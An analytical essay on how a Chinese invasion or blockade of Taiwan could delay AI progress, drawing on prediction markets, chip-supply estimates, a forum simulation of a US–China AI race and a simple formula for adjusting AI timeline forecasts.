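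*AI 2027* describes itself in its introduction as one of many possible futures and compares the difficulty of its task to that of predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, as it is when the American military games out conflicts over Taiwan. This is reasonable, but military planners play many games because a single one can't show how often a war would break out or how it would usually end.

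A war in a scenario is not good evidence that war is likely. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* depends on five events: a trade war that becomes a depression, a break between the United States and Taiwan, an invasion in late 2026, an American decision not to fight, and engineers succeeding in destroying their factory. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. As of early December 2026, China had not invaded.

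Writers can also have reasons to leave out a war that are unrelated to its probability. *AI 2027* is about what happens when AI takes over AI research. If the hawks had won the argument in mid-2026, OpenBrain might have spent much of 2027 short of chips, and there would have been no intelligence explosion that year. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the war does end the plot, and the last chapter is called "The Slumber". But its author wanted a future without superhuman AI and needed something to prevent it. Each choice fits the writer's story, and neither is much evidence about what China will do.

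A single storyline is useful for finding out how events depend on one another. *AI 2027* gives dates, shares of compute and reasons for each decision, so readers can find connections that a probability of war would not show. For example, a treaty might need working fabs in Taiwan, and China's motive to attack could be strongest when an attack would achieve least.

The detail in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario would also make it fairly easy to add a war. They already split the story at a committee vote in October 2027, and they invited others to write further branches. A third ending could begin in August 2027, with the hawks winning the argument, and trace what happens to the chip supply. It wouldn't have to be the most likely ending, since its writers could state how likely they thought it was. *An optimistic scenario for Taiwan* does something similar, giving a negotiated agreement without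 casualties a 25% chance.

Wargames could provide another estimate of the risk. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Publishing how often, and in which month of the game, players invaded Taiwan would give readers a rough frequency to compare with the crowd forecasts. That frequency would probably be too high, because players face no real consequences for starting a war.

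## Prediction markets and crowd forecasts

People on public forecasting sites lose points or money when they are wrong, unlike players in a wargame. On Metaculus, volunteers give probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each person's accuracy. On Manifold, people trade shares in events for play money, and on Polymarket they use real money. A share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 35 cents, people who think the event is more than 35% likely have a reason to buy, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, so the price is a rough estimate of the probability.

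### The chance of an invasion

The Metaculus user casens (2022) asked, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* By November 2025, 886 forecasters had answered. They gave a 0.4% chance of an invasion before the start of 2026, then about six weeks away, and 10% before the start of 2028.

Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* pays out according to the Metaculus answer. Its price was 32% in March 2026 and 35% in April, with about 1,000 traders. On Polymarket, the price of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 13% on 29 July 2026, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the market. Traders had exchanged $2.3 million on that question in total.

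The table also includes a smaller market, Manifold's *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*, and shows the annual risk each figure implies if the risk stays constant until the deadline.

| Question | Probability | Date of forecast | Participants | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casens, Metaculus: full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 | 886 | 5% |
| Manifold: full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32–35% | March and April 2026 | About 1,000 | 10–11% |
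| Manifold: invasion before 2027 | 7% | May 2026 | 24 | 11% |
| Orrery, Polymarket: invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 | Not given | 9% |

The rate of 4.5% a year used in earlier sections comes from the crowd forecast that McGuire and Ottinger cite. It is close to the Metaculus figure and about half of what the markets imply.

Market prices can overstate small risks, however. Suppose a Polymarket trader thinks the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 is 5%. In July the trader could bet against it at 87 cents and expect to get back 95 cents on average, a return of about 6% a year. A safe bond might pay nearly as much, so the trader has little reason to bet and push down the price of an invasion contract. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters don't tie up any money, but they also lose little by leaving an old forecast in place.

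Metaculus forecasters probably put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at about a quarter. Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan* quotes an undated Metaculus figure of 26%, and two other Metaculus forecasts are roughly consistent with it. On *Will the People's Republic of China control at least half of Taiwan before 2030?* (2024), forecasters put the chance of Chinese control at 13% in November 2025. They put it at 56% in a version of the question that assumes an invasion by 2030. If China could gain control only by invading, the chance of an invasion would be 13% divided by 56%, or about 23%. It would be lower if some of the 13% came from cases where Taiwan gave in without an invasion.

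A 10% chance before 2028 and about 25% before 2030 imply that the risk rises from 5% a year to about 9% a year in 2028 and 2029. American officials also see more danger after 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely because anti-corruption campaigns have helped delay China's military preparations and because Beijing hopes for a better outcome in Taiwan's 2028 election. China may consider force after that if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again. If the officials are right, assuming a constant annual risk overstates the danger to an AI milestone due in 2027 and understates it for one due in 2030.

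Professional analysts' estimates don't clearly differ from the markets'. In July 2026 Janes, a defence-intelligence company, put the chance of a large-scale invasion in the next 6 to 12 months at 7%, or 7–14% a year. Older forecasts seem less alarming, depending on their wording. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023 and found that many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, which need not mean an invasion, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low.

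### What counts as a war

According to a Manifold trader who quotes the rule, Metaculus counts an invasion only if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel are on Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. The question could therefore resolve "no" if Taiwan and its allies sank the invasion fleet at sea, even if missiles had already destroyed TSMC's fabs. The Polymarket rule that Orrery reproduces counts any offensive intended to take territory that Taiwan governs, including small inhabited islands. The capture of Kinmen, an island group just off the Chinese coast, would resolve that market "yes" without affecting any fabs. Polymarket's annual risk estimate is slightly lower than Manifold's, although its broader rule should make it higher.

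Neither rule counts a blockade by itself, so blockades have their own questions. In December 2024, the 56 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 30% by 2030 and 50% by 2035. By June 2025, those figures had risen to 40% and 70% among the 90 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following years?* (2023). Neither the probabilities nor the number of forecasters had changed by November 2025, so the 40% may have been out of date.

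An invasion of Taiwan would probably include a blockade, so the probabilities of the two can't be added together. With a 40% chance of a blockade and a 35% chance of an invasion, the chance of at least one is 40% if every invasion comes with a blockade and 75% if the two never happen together. The true figure is probably much closer to 40%.

Real-money traders on Polymarket were betting on a shorter deadline, June 2026. The price of a blockade by then reached 24% on 18 October 2025 and had fallen to 10% by 30 December, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). Because less time remained, the price would have fallen to about 18% by the end of December even at a constant monthly risk. The rest of the fall shows that traders had become less worried, even though China was holding live-fire drills near Taiwan at the time.

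A blockade can also meet a market's rules without harming AI. A market for 2026 listed by the data site Struct resolves yes if China uses force or threats to stop normal foreign commercial traffic to Taiwan's main ports or airports for at least 24 hours. A one-day interruption would barely affect chip buyers.

AI forecasters most need to know the chance of a long interruption in the chip supply, which none of these questions measures. A better question would be whether TSMC's revenue, which the company publishes monthly, will fall by more than half for six months in a row. An invasion, a blockade or a naval battle would then count only if it stopped production or exports for long enough. An earthquake or a collapse in demand could also meet the condition, so the question would need a second part about the cause.

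### Two prices for almost the same event

Some time before the end of 2025, Manifold listed "Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?" at 35% and "Will China invade Taiwan before 2030?" at 43%. Both appeared as related questions beside another market, *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030*, which is about the later price of computing power.

The shorter title might allow a smaller attack to count, which would justify part of the gap. But if the two questions mean the same thing, a trader can profit from the gap. Buying "yes" in the first market for 35 and "no" in the second for 57 costs 92 in total, and one of the two shares must pay 100. The profit is almost 9%, but it takes at least four years, so the return is about 2% a year. Few people would bother for that, especially in play money, so the gap can last.

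A forecaster who uses one of these prices should therefore treat it as uncertain by at least five to ten percentage points. Individual forecasters differ much more. A comment on Manifold cites a 2025 group forecast by Sentinel that gave a 43% chance that China would attempt an invasion by 2030, with a range of 20% to 70%. In another comment, a team of three Claude AI agents wrote that a price of about 33% is much too high and that 10–15% is easier to defend, noting that China can put pressure on Taiwan without the losses of a landing.

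Real-money markets can also be too thinly traded to give precise prices. Miller (2026), in *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan*, reported that about $9,148 would be enough to move a Polymarket contract on Taiwan by five percentage points. The implied probability of an invasion by the end of June 2026 had just risen from 2% to 2.6% in a day, after news that the United States had used thousands of missiles in Iran. The blockade market on Struct was even smaller, with 34 traders and a total volume of $546 in May 2026.

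### How a conditional market works

All these questions are only about war. To estimate how a war would affect AI, a forecaster needs a conditional market, in which people bet on one event assuming that another happens.

Suppose a prediction market sells a share that pays 100 cents if AGI arrives by 2035, but cancels all trades if China doesn't invade Taiwan before 2030. A trader who buys the share for 40 cents gets the money back if there is no invasion, so the trader can gain or lose money only if China invades. The share is worth buying if the chance of AGI by 2035 given an invasion is above 40%. The price is therefore an estimate of that chance.

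Without the refund, the share would pay only if both events happened. With a 35% chance of invasion and a 40% chance of AGI in that case, it would be worth 14 cents. A price of 14 cents could mean that traders thought an invasion unlikely, AGI unlikely, or both.

The refund also weakens the incentive to trade. If the chance of invasion is 35%, there is a 65% chance that the site will cancel the bet and return the money. A trader who finds a share priced 10 cents too low can therefore expect to gain only 3.5 cents, and has to leave the money in the market for years to get it.

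Metaculus uses the same idea without trading. Its forecasters answer a pair of questions, one for each outcome of the condition, and the site scores only the answer whose condition comes true. In one pair, *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, from a series called The Taiwan Tinderbox, 19 forecasters gave a 10% chance of an invasion if China disavows force and 41% if it doesn't.

A government that voluntarily disavows force has probably already decided against a war, so a disavowal by Beijing would mostly be evidence of its intentions. It might also reduce the risk somewhat by making an attack more embarrassing, but the pair of forecasts doesn't separate the two effects. The difference of 31 percentage points therefore doesn't show how much persuading Beijing to disavow force would reduce the risk.

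### Questions about war and AI

The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is directly about the effect of a war. Its creator wanted to know whether the disruption of the chip industry or a boost from military research would matter more. In December 2025 the price was 18%, with only 15 traders. The site will cancel the bets if there is no war.

The 18% is close to the guess of one critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. One trader thought a war would be too short for military research to outweigh the shortage of chips, and another expected it to be cataclysmic for the fabs. The other 82% includes the chance that a war would leave the date roughly unchanged, as well as the chance of a delay. The price also doesn't measure how long a delay would be, since a trader who expected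 two months would make the same bet as one who expected ten years.

The resolution rule is also loose. If a war starts before Metaculus's question on the date of AGI resolves, the market's creator will use that question to judge the war's effect. The rule sets no threshold for how far the date has to move and no time for measuring it. If AGI has already arrived by then, the creator will look for another measure. Traders are therefore partly betting on one person's judgment, which may come decades from now because the market stays open until 2070.

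Whether a war would delay "AI timelines" depends on which milestone the creator chose. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in November 2027, the first general AI in August 2033 and transformative AI in February 2044. The first two questions had about 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters, and the third had 164. A war in 2029 would come after the first date and long before the last, so it could leave the first milestone unaffected but badly delay the last.

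Those three dates are all-things-considered forecasts, so they should already allow for a war, but they don't show how much of the delay, if any, comes from Taiwan. On its question about weakly general AI, Metaculus lists a Chinese war over Taiwan before the milestone among the "key factors", which are notes that users can add, but doesn't attach a number to it. Metaculus also appears to have no pair of forecasts for an AI date with and without a war, although that format would be easy to use.

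Manifold has come closer to measuring the effect on chips. *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030* asks how many calculations per second a dollar will buy ten years after an invasion, compared with just before it. Five traders had produced this distribution, which adds up to 101% because of rounding:

| Performance per dollar after ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than half the earlier level | 8% |
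| Half to the same level | 11% |
| 1 to 2 times | 11% |
| 2 to 4 times | 24% |
| 4 to 8 times | 18% |
| More than 8 times | 29% |

The traders' median forecast is that ten years after an invasion, a dollar will buy about 3.6 times as much computing power as it did before the war. If performance per dollar normally doubled every two and a half years, it would rise 16-fold in a decade and 3.6-fold in under five years. On that assumption, the traders expect an invasion to set the industry back by roughly half a decade. They also see a 19% chance that a dollar will still buy less computing power after ten years than it did before the war.

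Five people's play-money bets are very weak evidence. The question also has no counterpart for a world without an invasion, so readers have to estimate the normal trend themselves. Its top bracket covers everything above eightfold, so it doesn't distinguish a moderate setback from no setback. Performance per dollar is a poor measure of how many chips buyers can get, and a good chip won't speed up AI much if nobody can buy it in quantity. Manifold also has a version for five years after an invasion, which is closer to the period that matters for most AI forecasts.

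Two of the other markets that Manifold listed beside this one concern damage to the chip industry. In one, priced at 33%, a user asks whether they will believe by 2030 that an invasion has destroyed a substantial number of TSMC's fabs. Dividing that price by the two invasion prices, 35% and 43%, gives a 77% to 94% chance that an invasion would destroy that many fabs. Traders therefore seem to expect heavy damage, though the eight-point gap between the invasion prices leaves a 17-point range in this estimate.

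In the second, traders gave a 79% chance that Nvidia would be worth more than three times as much as TSMC two months after an invasion. This question avoids many of the problems of one about AGI because it could be resolved quickly from public share prices. But the answer would be useful only when compared with the ratio just before the war, and it would reflect what investors expected rather than what had happened to AI.

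### Why better questions are missing

Taiwan and AI are both popular subjects on forecasting sites, but questions connecting them are lacking. A question about the effect of a Taiwan war on AGI has a distant deadline, depends on conditions and is hard to resolve, which may explain the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that many of the questions behind important disagreements have one or more of these problems, such as whether selling American chips to China will help China win the AI race.

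In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more deliberate way of finding useful questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change this estimate considerably. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

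McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer. A question scores well only if its event is both reasonably likely and important. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035 and a war a one-in-three chance by 2030. If a war would lower the chance of AGI to 30% and peace would raise it to 60%, the average change is about 13 percentage points. An event that would rule out AGI but has only a 1% chance would change the forecast by just one point on average.

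McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 interview-based questions with ten popular ones already on forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The researchers explain that popular questions are often about events that matter in themselves, and few people choose them for what they reveal about something else. The invasion questions fit that description, since most people who forecast a war over Taiwan have good reasons to care about it apart from AI.

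The study's summary ranks ten questions, five from the interviews and five from forecasting sites, and none mentions Taiwan or chip supply. The most informative question is about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response. Others are about AI systems that seek power, revenue from deep learning and the feasibility of pathogens that could cause extinction. The closest to chip supply is a popular question on compute restrictions. It ranks last, with 0.13% of the maximum possible score, compared with 6.34% for the top question.

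That low score measures how much a war would change the risk of extinction, not how much it would change AI timelines. A war could delay AI by years without changing that risk much, especially if extra time for safety work and a more dangerous race cancelled each other out. Small differences in the ranking mean little, because only eight forecasters took part and they made quick judgements about events decades away. A Taiwan war might rank much higher if the same method were used with "AGI by 2035" as the final outcome.

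### Later in worlds with a war, or later because of it

Even a heavily traded conditional market with exact rules could mislead a forecaster about how much a war would delay AI. It would estimate when AI arrives in scenarios where a war occurs, and that date can reflect factors other than the war itself.

A question about a war "before AGI" is especially misleading because a longer wait for AGI leaves more time for a war. If AGI is equally likely to be two or twelve years away, the risk of war is 4.5% a year, and a war has no effect on AI, then the chance of a war before AGI is about 9% in the two-year case and 42% in the twelve-year case. Learning that a war came first would therefore raise the probability of the twelve-year case from 50% to about 83%. A conditional market would correctly show later dates for AGI, but a careless reader would conclude that the war caused the delay. Asking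 about a war before a fixed date, such as 2030, removes most of this distortion.

Other distortions would remain. A global depression might both cut investment in AI and lead Beijing to start a war, so in many of the worlds with a war, AI would be late because of the depression. Fast AI progress could have the opposite effect. If China attacked because American companies were close to AGI, wars would be more common in worlds where AI was about to arrive. Market prices could then imply that AI would arrive at the usual time, or even early, in worlds with a war, even though each war had delayed it.

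A trader on the market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* objects that the counterfactual isn't really knowable, because even after AGI arrives, nobody can observe when it would have arrived without the war. The market's plan to use a Metaculus forecast partly avoids this problem. If the forecast date moves soon after a surprise attack, before much other news arrives, the change is a reasonable estimate of how much forecasters think the war has shifted AI timelines.

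That change would still be smaller than the war's effect if the forecasters had already considered war possible. Suppose they see a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 in peace, a 40% chance after an invasion and a 30% chance that China invades. Their overall forecast before an invasion is then 54%. If China invades, the forecast falls to 40%, a drop of 14 percentage points, although they believe the war reduced the chance of AGI by 20 points.

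## Estimates of how long a war would delay AI

Forecasters who include a war need to estimate how much damage it would do as well as how likely it is. Published estimates run from 20 months to 15 years, but nearly all are of how long chipmaking would take to recover. The delay to AI could be much shorter, because developers would keep the chips they already had.

### What the published figures measure

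*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, a figure it takes from another report without naming the report or explaining its method. The figure seems to estimate how soon Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's technology, and it is believable as an estimate of that. TSMC needed about three years for each of its 5 nm and 3 nm generations, according to the chip analyst Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, so 20 months is a little over half a generation. The other firms would also be catching up with a company that had stopped advancing, if the war ruined TSMC.

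At the other extreme, the podcast host Jordan Schneider wrote in 2022 that if a war or embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The claim concerns the volume of all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and fridges. Taiwan makes only about 20% of the world's semiconductors, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Losing a fifth of output would not take the world back two decades unless factories in other countries stopped too. Schneider expected that they would, because Samsung's and Intel's fabs, he said, could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs.

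Other estimates fall in between. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and cost $350 billion (Taipei Times, 2021). That cost now looks low, since TSMC's Arizona programme alone has reached $265 billion. A single advanced fab costs $20 billion or more and takes three to five years to start working, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. A Taiwanese government researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware thought that one missile on a key plant in Hsinchu, where TSMC has six major fabs, could stop production of new iPhones for three years.

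Patel gave the most useful recent estimate for AI in a second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in March 2026. He expects the industry to add hundreds of gigawatts of AI compute a year by the end of the decade. He thinks Intel and Samsung could supply perhaps 10 or 20 gigawatts a year without Taiwan.

That is a fall of at least 90%, partly because Patel's peacetime forecast is high. *Europe 2031* projects that the world will add about 340 GW between the start of 2026 and 2031, or roughly 60 GW a year. Compared with that rate, 10 to 20 GW is a fall of about 65–85%.

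| Source | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, citing a report | Time for other firms to match TSMC's technology | 20 months |
| SIA, cited by Taipei Times | Time and cost to replace Taiwan's foundries | 3 years, $350 billion |
| bne IntelliNews | Time to get one advanced fab working | 3 to 5 years |
| Tom's Hardware | Time without new iPhones after a strike on one key plant | 3 years |
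| Schneider, 2022 | Time that world chip output stays at early-2000s levels | Perhaps 15 years |
| Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026 | AI compute added each year around 2030 | 10–20 GW instead of hundreds |

### Why the figures differ so much

Most of the gap comes from the difference between matching TSMC's technology and matching its volume. Samsung could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still have only a small fraction of its capacity. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects American fabs to add expertise and diversify supply, but not to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future. A forecaster who treats 20 months as the length of the chip shortage will therefore greatly underestimate it.

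The estimates also differ in whether they assume the rest of the industry can keep working. Patel points out that chipmaking machines contain many chips from Taiwan, so toolmakers would struggle to build the equipment for replacement fabs. Most of the chips in these machines are not the most advanced, and some come from elsewhere. But Taiwan is also a major producer of older chips, so a country with a working AI fab could still lack cheap parts for its servers. In the earlier interview, Patel said Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28 nm chips, which include simple controllers and display drivers.

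The length of the delay would depend on engineers as well as fabs. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan could protect its chip industry, stress that experienced staff have knowledge they can't easily write down. They consider evacuating a crucial few of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees, probably to Japan or South Korea, but think it unlikely because Taiwan would have to hold out long enough and the irreplaceable staff would have to be identified beforehand. On Schneider's podcast, the SIA's director of technology policy said that without those engineers, the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind, even if it could build the fabs in a few years. That is more than three times his own organisation's three-year estimate, which suggests that the estimate assumes the engineers are available.

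Patel said that if every process engineer were flown out of Taiwan, TSMC would keep its know-how but would still have to rebuild its capacity in Arizona or elsewhere, which would take a long time.

The length of the delay also depends on the type of damage. Yadav and Reason think Taiwan is more likely to sabotage its fabs than to demolish them, for example by contaminating the optics of its lithography machines or spoiling the masks. Replacing these parts would be slow, but the buildings and most of the equipment would survive, whereas the longest estimates assume that the industry is gone. Some of the assumptions in Schneider's essay are also out of date. A commenter on it expects a milder slowdown than Schneider did, because TSMC's Arizona fab is now running and the United States has begun to deal with other weak points in its supply chain.

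### From lost chips to a later date

The loss of new chips, the loss of installed compute and the delay to an AI milestone are easy to confuse. Suppose AI developers have 100 units of compute when a war starts, and that their total would otherwise have grown 2.25-fold a year, as in Dean's forecast. The war removes 90% of new chips, and the remaining production keeps growing at the old rate. After one year the developers have 112.5 units instead of 225, so a 90% loss of new chips has caused a 50% loss of installed compute. After two years they have 141 units instead of 506, a loss of 72%.

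Estimating the delay requires a rule for how AI progress depends on compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI development, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, and halving compute slows it by about 29%. Under this rule, the same war causes very different delays depending on how close the milestone was when the war began.

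| Arrival of the milestone in peacetime | Delay caused by the war |
|---|---|
| 1 year after the war starts | 2 months |
| 2 years | 9 months |
| 4 years | 23 months |

These delays would be longer if the surviving fabs expanded more slowly, and shorter if Taiwan's production resumed. The estimates also assume that a war has already started. They show why a chip shortage lasting many years could delay a milestone by only a few months if that milestone is already near. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a delay of a few years, but to a much more distant milestone.

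In Whitfill and colleagues' model of a slowdown in spending, more demanding milestones are also delayed longer, because more of the work remains when the slowdown begins. They estimate that better algorithms have made training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. This progress would slow without more compute for experiments, but AI would keep improving even with no new chips.

Developers could also use older chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that this would raise the cost of training a leading model by a factor of less than 10 to 20. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold cost increase would offset about 20 months of growth, and a twentyfold increase about 26 months. A government could decide to pay the extra cost if enough older chips were available.

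### A simulation of the race after an invasion

The forum essay in which a war destroys Taiwan in March or November 2026 contains the only simulation we found of how the war would affect the AI race. The simulation covers OpenBrain and DeepCent, the rival projects in *AI 2027*, month by month from May 2025.

OpenBrain starts with 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, about nine times as many as DeepCent. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year, while DeepCent's grows fivefold. In May 2026 China pools its companies' compute for DeepCent, which then has 2.5 times as much as before. The United States pools its own companies' compute for OpenBrain when China invades Taiwan, but the US supply of new chips falls to a twelfth or an eighteenth of its earlier rate. In January 2027 DeepCent steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 and catches up.

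Each month a project makes progress equal to the square root of its compute, multiplied by a factor for how much its existing AI speeds up research. That factor depends only on how capable the AI already is, so the calculation can omit it and add up the square roots. A project succeeds when its sum reaches a fixed target. Without a war, OpenBrain would reach that target in about January 2028.

According to the essay, a March invasion followed by DeepCent's theft of Agent-2 leaves the United States with a lead of only three months, which is too short for it to stop and make its AI safe. A November invasion leaves eight months. Without the theft, the United States keeps a comfortable lead. The essay doesn't explain how these leads are measured. With the published code, the March case is even closer, and both projects reach the target in early 2028, with DeepCent ahead by a few weeks.

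The author also runs a version in which progress is proportional to compute, reasoning that automated researchers do more work when they have more chips. In this version, the two projects have done the same amount of computing by month 41 if the invasion happens in November, or by month 37 if it happens in March. The author concludes that any economic trouble that slowed OpenBrain further could make the United States lose its lead.

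### What drives the result

The American decision to pool compute affects OpenBrain's date about as much as the war does. The table shows the results of the square-root rule with and without the war, and with and without pooling, using the essay's harsher cut in chip supply.

| Case | OpenBrain reaches the target |
|---|---|
| No war, no pooling | January 2028 |
| War in March 2026, no pooling | January 2029 |
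| War in March 2026, with pooling | February 2028 |
| No war, pooling in March 2026 | July 2027 |
| War in November 2026, with pooling | November 2027 |

A war in March 2026 by itself delays OpenBrain by a year. If the government pools compute, the delay shrinks to a month, and a war in November 2026 puts OpenBrain two months ahead of its peacetime schedule. But the government could also pool compute without a war, and compared with that case, the March war still delays OpenBrain by about seven months.

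The growth of DeepCent's compute matters more for who wins. In the essay, an invasion would force both countries to rely on their own chips, but the code reduces only the American supply, so DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. That is hard to believe. In Dean's projection, China has about 5 million H100e at the end of 2026. If DeepCent held half of them, it would need 10 million more in 2027 to grow fivefold, but all chipmakers other than TSMC would make about 6 million. If DeepCent's compute instead grew 2.25-fold a year after China pooled it, OpenBrain would win the March case by about five months, even with the theft.

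The other assumption that favours China is the theft, which is unrelated to Taiwan and eliminates OpenBrain's lead in a single month. Without the theft, DeepCent would enter the post-invasion race far behind in accumulated progress.

After the initial cut, American chip supply is assumed to grow 3.4-fold a year again, which makes the war look too mild. Supply regains its pre-war level in a little over two years, only slightly longer than the 20 months for catching up in technology and much faster than most estimates for replacing volume.

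The square-root rule has weak support. It is based on a statement in *AI 2027* that quadrupling the rate of *algorithmic* progress would roughly double overall progress. That statement describes how two sources of progress combine and doesn't show what happens when compute changes. Gan uses the same exponent, but also as an assumption. Nobody has measured the exponent well, and the estimated delay depends heavily on it. If progress were proportional to compute, the March war without pooling would delay OpenBrain by about 21 months instead of 12.

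### Which country would lose more

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing competition over advanced AI, argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because the West would lose access to new AI chips. Patel argues that without Taiwan, China would have a more complete chip industry than the rest of the world.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is less sure whether a war would shift the balance of compute toward the United States or China. China also gets much of its compute from chips made in Taiwan, and during a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The essay suggests that the balance depends on whether American or Chinese chip production expands faster, and calls for proper modeling of the question. If each side sabotaged the other's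 fabs, the larger American stock of existing chips might be decisive.

These views conflict less than they seem to, since the United States could lose more new chips and still have more compute for years.

Longer-term forecasts diverge more. One analyst, cited by Tom's Hardware, expects China to become the leading electronics supplier because most of its supply chain is domestic. He expects American firms with their own fabs, such as Intel, to gain market share, and firms that only design chips to suffer massive losses. Nvidia is one of these designers, so his scenario is worse for American AI than for American chipmaking. The Institute for Economics and Peace, by contrast, thinks the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan could together come out stronger after rebuilding. It expects China to struggle to run captured fabs under sanctions and without their engineers.

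The lead in AI also depends on how much the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and the example is about a deliberate pause, but in a war, a chip shortage that slowed American AI would likewise give Chinese developers fewer new ideas to borrow. The forum simulation models a single theft instead of this steady flow.

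### The case that war would speed AI up

Wars can make governments spend far more on technology than they would in peacetime. Traders on the prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance that a war would make AI arrive sooner at only 18%, but a war could plausibly do so in three ways.

A government could move existing chips to its leading AI project, as in the simulation. A 2.5-fold increase in computing power equals about nine months of OpenBrain's peacetime growth, and moving chips takes effect much sooner than building a new fab. But the gain comes only once, and other companies lose the chips that the leader receives. A milestone that depends on one company's best system could therefore arrive earlier, even as AI spread more slowly through the economy.

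Governments could also build fabs faster. Patel expects countries to start building within weeks of a halt in Taiwanese exports and to ignore environmental rules. The Institute for Economics and Peace thinks the shock could speed up projects held up by bureaucracy. Faster construction would shorten the shortage, but chip production would start from a very low level, and emergency laws wouldn't provide trained engineers or missing machine parts.

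Money could also improve algorithms by paying for more researchers and better data. This would help most if AI systems could already do much of the research on a fixed number of chips. In that case, a government that treated AI as a weapon might gain more from extra effort than it lost from missing chip deliveries.

For the next few years, the case for a delay seems stronger. More spending couldn't make up for chips that were no longer being made, and AI companies would have to compete with the armed forces for the remaining supply. Patel expects that six months into a halt, the chips that now go into cars would be unavailable or reserved for military use. Military research may also focus on technologies other than AI. One trader on the prediction market notes that the expectation of an invasion is already driving innovation in drones.

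That last point suggests that fear of a war could speed AI up even if the war itself would slow it down. Before an invasion, governments can raise military spending and subsidise fabs while Taiwan is still delivering chips. A limited crisis could also speed AI up. Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that a long conflict in Iran would have little effect on the growth of AI compute unless it escalated dramatically, because it would not disrupt most of the supply chain. A blockade of Taiwan that delayed ships for inspection but let the chips through might affect compute growth almost as little, and it would alarm the US government far more.

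## Adding a war to a timeline model

A forecaster can use a short formula to combine a peacetime date for an AI milestone, a probability of war and an estimate of the delay war would cause. The results depend mostly on how far away the milestone is when the war starts.

### The combined formula

Let T be the time until the milestone arrives if there is no war, W the time until a war starts, and D the delay that the war causes. If the milestone comes first, the war is too late to affect it. The actual arrival time, A, is therefore:

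A = T, if T ≤ W

A = T + D, if W < T

Most forecasts give the chance of arrival by some deadline t. A war lowers that chance only when AI would have met the deadline in peacetime and now misses it. For that to happen, the peacetime date has to fall within the last D years before the deadline, and the war has to start before the peacetime date:

P(A ≤ t) = P(T ≤ t) − P(t − D < T ≤ t and W < T)

If the annual risk of war is a constant p that does not depend on AI progress, the chance of a war within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

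Suppose that, without a war, AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, which gives a 50% chance that it arrives within five. Suppose also that the annual risk of war is 8% and that a war delays AI by three years. A war can push AI past year five only if AI would otherwise have arrived between years two and five, which has a 30% chance. A war comes first in about a quarter of those cases, so the five-year forecast falls by 7.5 percentage points to 42.5%, and the median date moves from 5 years to about 5.9. With a 3% annual risk, the five-year forecast falls only to 47%.

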